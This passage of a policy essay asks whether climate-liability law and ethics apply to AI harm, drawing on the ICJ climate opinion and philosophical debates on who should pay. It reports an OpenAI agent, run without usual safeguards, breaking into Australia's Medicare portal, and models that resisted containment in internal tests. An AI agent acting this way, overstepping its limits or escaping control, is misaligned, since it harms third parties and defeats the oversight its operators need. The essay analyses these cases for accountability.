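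The opinion also answered a question left open by the negotiations on loss and damage, which was whether the climate treaties had replaced the general law on state responsibility. Some states argued that they had, citing Article 8 of the Paris Agreement. The Court found no sign that governments had intended this in Article 8, in paragraph 51 or in the Fund's rules. Declarations that island states and others made when they joined the treaties supported the Court's reading. Vulnerable countries can therefore accept money from the Fund and still pursue the states they hold responsible.

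### From a breach to compensation

A claimant can establish a state's responsibility without proving damage. A court could then declare the state in breach and order it to stop. Since the duty to protect the climate is owed to the whole international community, any state could bring such a claim, even one that had suffered no harm. Compensation is harder to get, because the injured state must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its own damage.

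Some states told the Court that nobody could prove such a link for climate change because the causes are too diffuse, while others wanted the Court to presume it. The Court rejected both positions and required proof in two steps. The claimant must first show that climate change contributed to an event or trend, which scientists can often establish. It must then show how far the damage is due to a particular state or group of states, which a court has to decide case by case. A state is not excused because others also emit. The injured state can bring a claim against one emitter without suing the rest, and the court can allocate part of the damage to the emitter.

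For the first step, Pakistan, for example, could use the estimates that climate change made the 2022 monsoon rain more intense. For the second, it would have to choose a state to sue, identify what that state should have done and from what date, and trace part of the flood damage to the state's failure to do it. The Court thought this would be harder than in a case of local pollution but not impossible.

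If the extent of the damage remains uncertain, a court can in exceptional cases award a rough lump sum. Foster compares this with the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Uganda over armed conflict, in which the Congo sought about $13 billion and the Court awarded $325 million, or 2.5%. Foster thinks a climate claimant might prudently expect no more than a similar lump sum or a declaration that the other state broke the law. A defendant might also object that deciding the case would require the Court to judge the conduct of states that were not party to it. And the Court can only decide disputes between states that have consented to its jurisdiction, and the United States and China have not given general consent.

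A legal right can still help a country that never goes to court. *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* argues that uncertainty about the law has strengthened high emitters' position, because negotiations over money would go differently if both sides knew that some of it was owed. This is plausible, but there is little sign so far that the opinion has changed negotiations. Sixteen months after it was issued, governments at COP31 removed even a request for new contributions to the Fund.

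### The General Assembly resolution of May 2026

Vanuatu took the opinion back to the General Assembly and proposed a follow-up resolution. Early versions would have created an International Register of Damage to record evidence of harm attributable to climate change. Claimants could have used that evidence later, though the register could not have ordered anyone to pay. After nearly a dozen consultations, the negotiators removed the register to win more support, according to Ada Derana's *UN votes to support strong action on climate change despite US efforts*. JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution confirming state obligations to combat climate change* reported that the United States had pressed Vanuatu to withdraw the whole draft.

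The Assembly adopted the resolution on May 20, 2026, by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. UN Geneva's *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. The resolution calls on states to comply with the obligations the Court identified. It also keeps the Court's finding that a state in breach may owe "full reparation to injured states", as the Bangladeshi news agency BSS noted.

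The follow-up is weak. The UN Secretary-General will report in 2027 on ways to improve compliance, and the Assembly will return to the matter in 2028. But the report must avoid "implying any determination of responsibility". Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026) criticizes this restriction because it prevents the Secretary-General from saying who should pay. Vanuatu's own delegate assured the Assembly that the text did not assign responsibility to any state, according to UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026). Algeria, speaking for a group that included several oil producers, complained that the text asked developing countries to act without mentioning the financial support they were owed. It proposed an amendment on finance, which China co-sponsored. Vanuatu opposed reopening the text.

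General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, although JURIST reported that this one gave the Court's opinion legal force. Such resolutions can be evidence of what states believe the law to be, and 141 votes would normally be strong evidence. But some states that voted in favor did so with reservations. In *The UK's explanation of vote on the UN General Assembly resolution*, the British government, one of those states, said it still had reservations about applying customary law to the protection of the climate.

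China also voted in favor, according to E&E News' *UN climate resolution passes despite US opposition*. Inside Climate News' *U.N. General Assembly Embraces Court Opinion* reports that the American delegate, Tammy Bruce, told the Assembly that the supposed duty to prevent cross-border harm to the global climate was "legally wrong". The United States is also the most important host state for AI. A government that denies this duty for the climate, where the science is settled, is unlikely to accept it for AI.

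### Do host states already have a duty to regulate dangerous AI?

Suppose a government knows that a company on its territory is running AI agents that can break into foreign computer systems, and does nothing. It is arguably breaching the Corfu Channel rule by allowing its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. If the Court's reasoning on emissions carries over to AI, the government could not defend itself by saying that the company is private, because it would be answering for its own failure to regulate. It would also have to act before an accident happened, because the duty to prevent environmental harm begins as soon as there is a risk of significant harm. The required care increases with both the probability and the seriousness of that harm, so even a small chance of a global catastrophe could require a great deal of care.

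Uncertainty about the probability would not be a complete excuse either. Under the precautionary principle, which is also in the Rio Declaration, states should not use incomplete science as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The ICJ agreed with an earlier ruling that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of a risk.

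Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply this principle to human extinction. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability, but argue that precaution is a general principle of international law. Together with the right to life in human rights law, they argue, it already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk.

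The ICJ's opinion supports only part of this argument. The Court used the precautionary principle to interpret other duties, not to create new ones. The principle could make a duty to prevent AI harm more demanding, but lawyers would first have to find that duty elsewhere in the law. The right to life is a better source, since it already requires states to protect people from known dangers. However, a state owes its human rights duties mainly to people within its jurisdiction, so Americans would have a stronger claim than Australians to protection from an American company's AI. The right to life would therefore be of little help to people in other countries seeking compensation.

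The climate opinion is also of limited use for AI because the duty to prevent harm that the Court described there protects the environment. That duty applies directly to a data center's emissions, and it might apply if an AI system caused a chemical spill across a border, but it does not obviously apply to stolen data or lost jobs. For these, a claimant would need the broader Corfu Channel rule and would have to show that somebody had violated its rights. A break-in at a government agency might well qualify, but competition from cheaper software would not, no matter how many call-center workers lost their jobs.

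### What a claim over AI would lack

In the climate case, the Court could judge diligence by commitments that states had already made. The parties to the Paris Agreement have agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, and each must submit a more demanding national plan every five years. The IPCC's reports provide an accepted account of the danger.

States have made few comparable commitments on AI. Druzin and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's 2024 convention as the first binding treaty on AI's risks. Its drafters deliberately kept its principles general, however, and it does not specifically address the risk of extinction. A court would have no agreed rule on how much testing a host state must require before a company deploys a model, or how quickly the state must warn other countries of an incident. The claimant would have to show what a reasonable government would have done, and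 the host state could reply that other governments had done no more than it had.

A due diligence standard for AI could develop without a new treaty. The ICJ held that non-binding norms and recommended technical practices can help define due diligence, and that the required care can increase as knowledge improves. If governments agreed on a method of testing whether AI agents can escape their restrictions, a host state that ignored it would be easier to fault in court. For now, judges would have to reason by analogy, since no international court has applied these rules to AI.

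To hold the United States responsible for the Medicare breach, Australia would need to show that the American government had failed to take reasonable measures, for example by not requiring companies to contain the agents they run internally. It would not need to prove that the government had any part in what OpenAI's agent did. To get compensation, Australia would also have to show that this failure led to the breach. But Australia's own deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, so a court might find that the harm was not significant enough for the duty to apply.

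Australia might have a stronger complaint about the delay, since OpenAI took nearly three months to email the agency. In environmental law, due diligence can require a state to notify others of a risk. If a similar duty applied here, Australia could argue that the United States should have made companies report such incidents promptly. A court could declare a breach of that duty without proof of financial loss. But the duty would fall on the state, so the case would depend on what American officials knew, or should have arranged to find out.

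### The careful host state

Suppose two states each host a developer whose AI system shuts down hospital computers in a third country. The first state had no rules for AI, and ordinary testing would have revealed the fault. The second licensed and inspected its developer and required the best tests available, and nobody could have foreseen the failure. The damage is the same, but only the first state has breached a duty of due diligence. Victims of the second failure would have to sue the developer under some country's domestic law or bear the loss themselves.

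Strict liability would close this gap. Under the 1972 convention on damage from space objects, a state that launches a satellite must pay for the damage the satellite does on the ground, even if the state was careful. The nuclear conventions place a similar liability on the plant's operator. Under either model, the hospitals could claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless, but they would still have to prove that the AI system caused the damage.

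Host states would have to agree to such a treaty. The ICJ left open whether forms of strict liability are developing in international law, but it did not find that any applies to states' emissions. During the Cold War, the two superpowers accepted strict liability for damage from falling satellites. High emitters have refused it for greenhouse gases. *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* attributes this to their view that the damage is a necessary part of beneficial, or at least very profitable, industrialization. Governments that expect similar gains from AI have the same reason to refuse strict liability for it.

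## Should those who caused the danger pay?

A host state that regulates its AI developers carefully owes nothing under the duty of due diligence, whatever damage they do. Some philosophers who write about climate change think morality is stricter and requires whoever causes a harm to pay for it, even if they were not careless. Their critics reply that early emitters did not know they were doing harm, that most of them are dead, and that countries are the wrong parties to charge. These objections are much weaker when the parties to be charged are AI developers, which are few, recent and aware of the danger. But most of the harm feared from AI has not happened, and when harm does happen, several companies, users and governments may have contributed to it.

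### The case for historical responsibility

Shue (1999), in *Global environment and international inequality*, starts from the rule that people should clean up their own mess, which parents everywhere teach their children. The rule discourages messes that do more harm than good, but Shue thinks its fairness matters at least as much. Someone who keeps the benefits of an activity and leaves the damage to others gains at their expense, without asking them. They may then demand that he carry extra burdens in future, at least large enough to cancel the advantage he took. Shue considers industrialization a clear case, because it damaged everybody's atmosphere while most of the gains went to the countries that industrialized. His principle demands more than the OECD's polluter-pays principle, which only put the cost of future pollution into prices.

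Neumayer (2000), in *In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, gives three reasons for counting past emissions. Global warming depends on the gas that has built up over time, not on any single year's emissions. Polluters should compensate for damage they caused. And nobody owns the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, so everyone should have an equal share of it, regardless of when or where they live. From the last of these he derives a formula for what a country owes:

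*Emission debt = the sum, over all years counted, of (the country's emissions − its share of world population × the world's emissions)*

The formula counts only gas that is still in the atmosphere at the end of the period. If a country with 5% of the world's people emitted 20 of the world's 100 tons in one year, its equal share was 5 tons, so its debt grows by 15 tons. Countries that emitted less than their share have a credit, and the debts and credits add up to zero. Neumayer wanted to use these debts to divide up future rights to emit, so that countries in debt would have to cut emissions faster or buy permits from the others. He cites a calculation that developed countries, with about 21% of the world's people, had caused 85.9% of the rise in carbon dioxide since 1800.

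Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, accepts that polluters should often pay but thinks the principle is incomplete. Polluters owe something for exceeding a fair share, but the principle does not specify what that share is. Neumayer proposes an equal amount per person. AI has no obvious equivalent. For harms such as data breaches, the fair share is presumably zero. Economic disruption is more difficult, because companies are normally free to take customers from each other, and somebody would have to decide how much disruption is too much.

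Caney also distinguishes two versions of the principle. Under what he calls the micro-version, a polluter pays for the particular damage it caused. Under the macro-version, polluters pay as a group for the damage they did together, each in proportion to its pollution. Climate claims need the macro-version because nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Many claims over AI could use the micro-version. For example, OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, and no other developer contributed to the break-in.

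### Early emitters could not have known

For most of the industrial era, people who burned coal did not know they were changing the climate. Caney thinks it would be extremely harsh to charge them for something they could not have anticipated. Butt (2016), in *Historical Emissions*, uses the philosopher Derek Bell's wording of the principle behind this objection, that people who are excusably ignorant of the consequences of their actions should not be liable for the costs. Butt also quotes Rudolf Schüssler, who compares strict liability for such emissions to making a whole clan answer for one member's deeds.

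Opinions differ on when ignorance stopped being an excuse. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius published a paper on how carbon dioxide in the air affects ground temperature in 1896, but Neumayer thinks the public and decision makers became aware of the greenhouse effect only in the mid-1980s. Many philosophers set the date at 1990, when the IPCC published its first report.

Shue replies that the objection confuses punishment with responsibility. He argues that it would be unfair to punish the owners of early coal-burning factories, for example by demanding double or triple damages. But it is fair to make them pay for the damage they did, because otherwise they would be treating other people as servants who clean up after them. Caney objects that if it is unfair to punish people who could not have known about the harm, it is unclear why it is fair to make them pay for it. He thinks that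 Shue considers only the interests of the victims and not those of the people who would have to pay.

The law on blasting, which makes even careful companies pay for the damage they cause, supports Shue less than it first appears to. A blasting company knows that dynamite is dangerous, so it can buy insurance and include the cost in its prices, but a mill owner in 1850 could not insure himself against a danger that nobody had described to him.

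Alexa Zellentin, whom Butt discusses, argues that early industrialists were not entirely innocent, because they had some indication that they were starting something they could not fully control. But a vague sign that industry might harm the environment is weak evidence that anyone should have foreseen global warming. Zellentin also argues that people who infringe others' rights can owe them a remedy even if they are not to blame.

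Another reply, which Caney adopts in his own version of the principle, is to charge only for emissions since 1990. This version is also the easiest to defend under ordinary liability law. Legal Planet's *Responsibility for Historic Harm* (2018) explains that negligence depends on whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm, and argues that climate damage met this test by 1990 at the latest. But the cutoff would reduce what poor countries could claim, since more than half of emissions up to 2019 came before 1990. Duus-Otterstrom (2024), in *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits*, argues that older emissions still matter because people benefit from them today. That is a different basis for payment, which the next section discusses.

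Butt accepts that early emitters were not to blame, but argues that their ignorance excuses them only if knowledge would have changed what they did. He imagines a company that makes a pesticide from either of two substances, whichever is easier to get. It learns that one of them makes people ill but goes on using both. Later it turns out that the other substance, which scientists had believed to be safe, is just as harmful. The company cannot honestly tell the people harmed by the second substance that it would have stopped if it had known, because it kept using the first after learning of the harm.

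Butt thinks the industrial powers resembled this company. They subjugated much of the world while they were industrializing, and they kept emitting after scientists had explained the danger. However, Mintz-Woo notes that what emitters did later is only indirect evidence of what they would have done earlier had they known the danger. By 1990 whole economies depended on fossil fuels, so stopping was much harder than never starting would have been. Butt himself mentions that governments acted quickly in 1987 to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. His argument is plausible for governments that ruled empires, but under it people today would pay because of a guess about what earlier generations would have done, which the 1990 cut-off avoids.

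### What AI developers know

AI developers cannot plead ignorance of the risks, because they gave many of the warnings themselves. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Responsibility for climate damage is often counted from 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. If AI needs a similar starting date, it can hardly be later than May 2023.

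The warnings have since become more specific. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found such models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks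 to improve security and alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend).

Butt asks what people would have done if they had known about the danger. For today's AI developers, this is easy to answer, because they do know and are still building AI.

Even so, a developer can know that AI is dangerous in general without foreseeing a particular accident. Butt borrows an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson in which a man turns on his hallway light and, through a series of extraordinary coincidences, burns his neighbor. Butt sees no compelling reason to make him pay. Developers can foresee that an AI agent might break into a computer system, since they build safeguards against such behavior. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was running the agent without the usual safeguards. Slow effects on employment or politics are harder to foresee, so a developer might be able to plead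 ignorance of some of them.

Using the warnings as evidence also discourages companies from giving them. If a chief executive's public warning can later support a claim against the company, its lawyers will advise silence, and everyone else will learn less about the danger. The negligence test that Legal Planet describes partly avoids this problem because it depends on what a reasonable company would have foreseen. A company therefore gains little by keeping quiet about a risk that its competitors have already described.

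### Many emitters are dead

Victorian mill owners are dead and cannot pay for their emissions, so supporters of historical responsibility usually charge their country instead, on the view that Britain itself emitted the gases and still exists. Neumayer compares this with Germany, where most young people seem to accept that they are accountable as a people for Nazi crimes, although none of them is to blame. He adds that emitting greenhouse gases is not comparable to genocide.

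Caney objects that when a country is billed, its people pay, even though they had no say in what happened in the 19th century and some would have opposed it. He also gives the example of a family that sent a son to Eton, an expensive English school, several generations ago. He says it would be bizarre to give one of the son's descendants a worse education now to even things out.

Yet people do inherit public debts. Taxpayers repay government bonds issued before they were born, and few of them think this unjust, partly because they also inherit the roads and schools that the money paid for. Shue similarly argues that a child born in Belgium in 1975 had far better prospects than one born in Bangladesh because of earlier industrial activity. But the Belgian would then be paying because she benefited, even though she polluted nothing, and Caney rightly says that this abandons the polluter-pays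 principle.

AI developers do not yet have this problem. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and most of the people who made the important decisions are still alive. When a company pays for something it did ten years ago, some of the cost falls on shareholders who invested later. But they chose to invest, could have asked about possible claims beforehand, and can sell their shares much more easily than citizens can leave a country.

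However, companies fail more easily than states. Claims from a disaster could bankrupt the developer that caused it, and victims might then find the polluter gone within a year rather than a century.

### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive them. A large social change affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the population is made up of entirely different people than it would have been without the change. Without the Industrial Revolution, probably nobody now alive would have been born. A flood victim in Pakistan therefore cannot say that industrialization made her worse off, because without it she would not have existed. This is called the non-identity problem.

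One answer is that communities are more stable than individuals. Caney draws on Edward Page, who argued that industrialization may have changed who lives in a country without changing which countries exist, so a country can be worse off than it would have been otherwise. Others reply that a country's losses matter only as losses to its people, which brings the problem back. A claim can also rest on rights. Caney argues that everyone has a human right not to suffer from drought, flooding, disease and forced relocation caused by climate change, and someone can have that right without being worse off than in a world with no industry.

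Neither reply is needed for recent emissions. A farmer born in 1980 was already alive when the emissions since 1990 took place. If those emissions helped destroy her crops, they made her worse off in the ordinary sense. The problem mainly affects older emissions, which the 1990 cut-off already excludes.

Nearly all present AI harm is recent enough that its victims existed before the events that caused it. The Medicare portal and its operators existed before OpenAI's agent arrived, and so did the workers whose jobs AI may replace. The non-identity problem will matter for AI only when people seek compensation for how AI changed the world before they were born. In 2060, for example, someone might complain of growing up in a country that AI had impoverished, even though her parents met only because AI had put them both out of work.

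### Countries are the wrong unit

In their 2010 book *Climate Change Justice*, the American law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach reject special climate obligations for countries with high past emissions. Kelleher's review, *Eric A. Posner and David Weisbach, Climate Change Justice* (2016), summarizes some of their stronger arguments. They argue that much of the emitting before the 1980s was innocent, that no country could have solved the problem alone, and that past generations of Americans brought the rest of the world substantial benefits as well as harms.

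Sunstein and Posner's earlier paper, *Climate Change Justice*, puts the objection to charging countries more sharply, arguing that many people who did nothing wrong would have to compensate many people who are not victims. In a version for the Cato Institute, they accept that people who wrongfully harm others in another country owe them a remedy. Their objection is therefore to applying corrective justice to whole nations, not to corrective justice itself.

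Caney mentions two possible defenses of charging countries. It may be impossible to measure what each person or company emitted, so the national total would be the best approximation. Or a state may be answerable because it allowed the emissions. The first defense is a matter of convenience and weakens as records improve. Under the second, the state pays for its own conduct, much as the International Court of Justice based a state's responsibility on its failure to regulate. But this does not justify charging a state for everything its inhabitants emitted before anyone could have told it to regulate them.

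Shue replies that poor countries have mostly had to pay for the benefits they received, such as medicines and technology, often by going into debt. Neumayer would allow a small discount for benefits that really were shared. AI developers may soon point to similar benefits in medicine and science, but a benefit to one person, such as the detection of a tumor, does not compensate another person whose savings an AI system lost.

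Those seeking compensation for AI harm can usually claim it from the company rather than from a country. The objection returns if they claim it from the company's host state, because Americans who have never used ChatGPT, and who perhaps voted for stricter rules, would then pay through their taxes for what OpenAI did. That would be fair only to the extent that the government itself had failed, for example by ignoring a danger it knew about.

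### Poor emitters would have to pay too

Caney thinks it would be unfair to make a poor country pay, even if it emits a great deal, but does not conclude that the polluter-pays principle is wrong. If the country became rich for unrelated reasons, it ought to pay for its earlier pollution. Its poverty therefore postpones the payment, and the principle needs a companion rule that protects the poor. Waterhouse (2025), in *Climate Redress Revisited*, adds that rising emissions in developing countries come from providing for basic needs. China and India are among the largest emitters in total but not among the top 25 per person.

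None of the leading AI developers is poor in this sense, and they are not training models to meet their own basic needs. But the problem could affect companies that use their models, such as the Southeast Asian firm in Tran's medical chatbot example. If the chatbot harms patients and the law treats only the firm as the polluter, the firm has to pay all the compensation even though it is poorer than the developer.

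### AI development is mostly lawful

Carmen Pavel, a political philosopher, argues that polluting is wrong only if it exceeds limits that a legitimate legal process has set. Driving, manufacturing and generating electricity serve good purposes, and a community has to decide how much pollution to accept for them. Paul Bou-Habib reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that most governments could not know how much they were entitled to emit before there were agreed limits. Both arguments would help AI developers, because training a large model is legal almost everywhere, such models have good uses, and governments have hardly begun to agree on how much risk is too much.

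Still, a risk can be unacceptable even when it is uncertain where the limit should be. Someone who drives past a school at 150 kilometers an hour is reckless even if no speed limit is posted. A developer whose own staff think a model is unsafe has reason to suspect that the model exceeds any limit a sensible government would set. If the developer has also lobbied against setting a limit, it cannot fairly use the lack of one as an excuse.

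Lawful development can also lead to harm that nobody is entitled to inflict. A community might reasonably accept some exhaust fumes in order to have cars, but Australia never agreed to tolerate some break-ins in exchange for AI.

A more serious difficulty is that much of the feared harm has not happened. Shue's principle applies to someone who has already imposed costs on others. Past emissions have already warmed the planet, but a dangerous model that never causes an accident may leave no one poorer. For now, historical responsibility supports claims over particular incidents. It cannot support a claim over a global catastrophe until the catastrophe has happened, when it may be too late to collect. The section "Can compensation be owed for a risk before harm occurs?" discusses whether exposure to the risk itself creates a debt.

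### Charging producers or consumers of fossil fuel

A power plant burns coal from a mining company to make electricity, which a factory uses to make a shirt for a buyer in another country. Any of the four could be the polluter. Caney considers individuals, companies, states and international institutions that promote growth, and expects the right answer to involve several of them.

One reason to charge producers is that there are few of them. Mintz-Woo cites research by Richard Heede and others that traces most emissions since industrialization, excluding those from land use, to a surprisingly small number of private and public producers. Another reason is that producers knew about the danger. According to Waterhouse, companies and governments learned of it about five decades ago, and corporate interest in profits often helped to stall the move to cleaner energy.

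The case for charging consumers is that they burn the fuel, or pay others to, and get heat, light and transport in return. Waterhouse notes that hospitals, schools and water systems all depend on energy. A mining company can say it only supplied what people wanted. But consumers often know much less than producers. Wündisch (2017), in *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Individual Excusable Ignorance after 1990*, argues that individuals, unlike governments, may be able to plead ignorance even for emissions after 1990. This could be true even of highly educated people.

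The choice between charging producers and charging users matters much less for future emissions than for past ones. A producer that must pay for each future ton will raise its price, so heavy users will bear much of the cost. But a company cannot charge its old customers more for past emissions, so the money has to come from its present owners.

A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever burns the coal, which makes it simple to charge the producer. The harm from an AI model depends heavily on who uses it and for what. If developers had to pay for all of that harm and passed the cost on evenly, a hospital that used a model carefully would help pay for the damage done by a fraudster who used the same one. So there is more reason to consider charging others besides the producer for AI than for carbon dioxide.

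### Who is the polluter in AI?

Suppose an AI agent empties the savings accounts of several thousand people in another country. A developer trained the model, and a second company, the deployer, built it into a financial assistant that a customer was using at the time. The company that supplied the chips, the investors who paid for the training, and the host state that allowed it also contributed. Who should pay depends on what went wrong.

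If the customer told the agent to steal the money, the customer is a thief and should pay first. The comparison with fossil fuel fits least well here, because a driver who burns gasoline doesn't intend to flood anyone. But the thief's guilt does not clear the others. A developer that released its model knowing that people could easily talk it into stealing helped make the theft possible. The thief may also be impossible to find, or unable to repay more than a fraction of the money.

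If the customer only asked for help with a tax return, no person set out to steal the money. The deployer may have chosen to give the agent access to a payment system without requiring a person to approve each transfer, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. Or the deployer may have followed all the instructions, and the agent stole the money because of a flaw in its training that only the developer could have found. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had trained the agent, deployed it and given it the task, so no other party shared the blame.

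Developers that publish their models for anyone to download complicate this division. A stranger can remove the safeguards from a copy, and the developer can neither see this nor withdraw the copy. But the developer gave up that control deliberately, so if it could foresee that people would remove the safeguards, it should answer for at least part of the result, even if having less control reduces its responsibility.

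The chip supplier has a weaker connection to the theft. Chips are necessary for AI as furnaces are for burning coal, and we do not usually charge furnace makers for climate damage. A chip supplier cannot tell which of its customers' training runs will produce a model that steals. It would bear more responsibility if it knowingly sold chips to a developer that had no safeguards.

Investors who have no say in how a company is run already bear some of the cost, because the company pays claims with money that would otherwise belong to them. The only justification for charging them more would be the profits they receive, which is the beneficiary-pays principle again. Large investors that push a company to release a model early are different, because they helped make the decision.

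The host state is the only one of the six that can impose the same precautions on all developers in its territory. It should pay for failing to do so, which is close to the existing legal duty. But it is hard to call the state a polluter if it regulated well and the agent still stole the money.

On this view, the developer is usually the right one to charge, because it usually knows most about the model's dangers and can do most to reduce them. But it is not the only polluter, and a rule that always charged the developer would give deployers and users little reason to be careful. A court could let victims recover everything from the developer, which could then claim against the deployer or the thief. Victims in other countries would then not have to work out who in an American supply chain was responsible. The section "Can a developer's share of AI harm be measured like a share of emissions?"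 covers how large each share should be.

### Rivals would have built it anyway

A developer may reply that if it had not built its models, a rival would have built something similar, so the world is no worse off. High emitters can make a similar argument. Posner and Weisbach think it would have been futile for one country to transform its energy system while the others did not.

The reply is largely correct as a claim about the speed of AI development. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

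The claim that a particular harm would have happened anyway is usually false. Another company might well have built an agent as capable as OpenAI's by June 2026, but it would not necessarily have run that agent without the usual safeguards, and the agent would have been very unlikely to break into the same Australian portal. Similarly, the savers in the imaginary theft lost their money because of one flawed system, and similar systems elsewhere would not have emptied their accounts.

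Even if someone else would have caused the same harm, that is a poor reason not to pay. If two pickpockets are following the same tourist and one takes her wallet, he has to give it back, even if the other would have taken it a minute later. Otherwise each could point to the other and the tourist would get nothing. The International Court of Justice likewise held that a state is not excused just because others also emit.

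The reply works better as a defense against blame than as a defense against paying. A developer may be right to continue if it sincerely believes that its rivals are more careless and that it can make AI safer by staying among the leaders. But Shue's distinction between punishment and responsibility applies more strongly to the developer than to the mill owners, because the developer knows the risk it is taking. An ambulance driver who scrapes a parked car on the way to an emergency may have been right to hurry, but the car's owner should still be paid for the repair.

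The developers cannot use this defense as a group. If all of them had held back, there would have been no rival to build the systems instead. Altman and Brockman proposed on November 30 that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, which assumes that the companies could hold back together. American companies might fairly answer that such an agreement would achieve little without the Chinese developers, who are only months behind. That is a reason to include the Chinese developers in the agreement and to have them pay a share of the compensation.

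## Should those who profited pay?

Many early emitters are dead or could not have known the harm they were causing, but people still hold much of the wealth they created. Philosophers therefore turned to the beneficiary-pays principle, under which those who gained should pay. Claims against AI developers usually don't need this principle, because the developers are alive and know the danger. It matters more for investors, suppliers and host states, which gain from AI without training the models. However, it is unclear who has gained so far. In late 2026 OpenAI was losing money, Anthropic's shareholders had large unrealised gains, and much of the benefit was going to users, some of them in countries that might ask for compensation.

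### Following the money

One argument is that whoever now controls unjustly acquired resources should pay. Mintz-Woo explains that this lets philosophers trace the wealth instead of the emitters. A woman born in Manchester in 1990 emitted nothing in 1850, but under this argument she should pay if she inherited a fortune made from a Victorian cotton mill. Page (2012), in *Give it up for climate change*, applied the idea to states, arguing that those that benefit most from the activities that cause climate change should bear the greatest share of the cost of preventing dangerous warming.

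In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, Butt makes the underlying moral argument with a story about four farmers on an island. Each needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to live. One works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos, while the others work five hours a day and grow 200 each. One of these three secretly tries to divert the island's underground river towards her own land, but she botches the job, and both her crop and one neighbor's fail. The water ends up on the land of the other neighbor, who harvests 400 kilos. The culprit kills herself, and the ruined farmer will die unless somebody gives her 200 kilos.

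If the duty to compensate the ruined farmer fell on whoever could most easily do it, it would fall on the hard worker, who has 500 kilos to spare. Butt thinks the lucky neighbor has the stronger duty, since she has her extra 200 kilos only because of what the culprit did to the farmer.

Butt extends this to victims who are not in desperate need. Suppose an enemy of the family tampers with a will, so that a stranger inherits an estate meant for the daughter. The stranger says she regrets this but keeps the estate. He argues that keeping it is incompatible with her regret, because anyone who sincerely condemns an injustice must be willing to help undo its effects. In most cases the wrongdoer should pay first. But if the wrongdoer cannot or will not pay, and the beneficiary knowingly does nothing, she becomes a wrongdoer herself.

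For AI, this argument is most useful when the developer has gone bankrupt. A company might skip safety tests, pay out the savings as dividends, and collapse after its agent empties several thousand bank accounts. The account holders could recover nothing from the company, but its shareholders would still have the dividends.

### Does the gain have to come from a wrong?

The beneficiary-pays principle has two versions, which correspond to unjust enrichment and wrongful enrichment in law. If a bank pays you the same debt twice, you are unjustly enriched and have to return the second payment, although you did nothing wrong. Secretly renting out your neighbor's holiday house is wrongful enrichment, because you gain by breaching a duty to her. You have to hand over the rent even if the house is undamaged.

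In a 2012 paper, Page defended a version modeled on unjust enrichment, which does not depend on wrongdoing. It would therefore cover profits made before anybody understood the greenhouse effect, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants to charge for old emissions. The philosopher David Heyd has suggested how such profits could be at other people's expense. If everyone is entitled to an equal share of the atmosphere, as Neumayer argued, those who use more are in effect taking from everyone else.

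But people constantly gain from each other without owing anything. If your downstairs neighbor heats her apartment all winter, she also warms your floor, but you don't owe her a share of the heating bill. Anyone claiming unjust enrichment has to explain why a gain is more like the double payment than the warm floor. Page (2024), in *Benefiting at the Expense of Climate Change*, concludes that the profits of fossil fuel use do not meet this test, because they did not come from a mistaken transfer of anyone's assets.

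He now bases the duty on wrongdoing. In his view, large companies and states did wrong when they kept profiting from excess emissions although they knew the science and had endorsed the goal of limiting climate change. He compares them to someone who sells water from a shrinking public lake that others depend on, where no law forbids it. He proposes a windfall tax on large corporations to finance an international fund, which would distribute the profits among everyone with an equal right to use the atmosphere.

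Page's newer version of the principle is easier to defend but loses much of its appeal, because it may not cover profits from the period of excusable ignorance. The polluter-pays principle also has trouble covering those profits.

The version of the argument that does not depend on wrongdoing is even harder to apply to AI, because developers do not use up a shared resource the way emitters use up the atmosphere. The nearest equivalent is perhaps the body of human writing on which developers train their models, but others can still use a text after a model has trained on it. At most, the use of their work might entitle writers to a share of the profits, which is different from compensating people for being put in danger.

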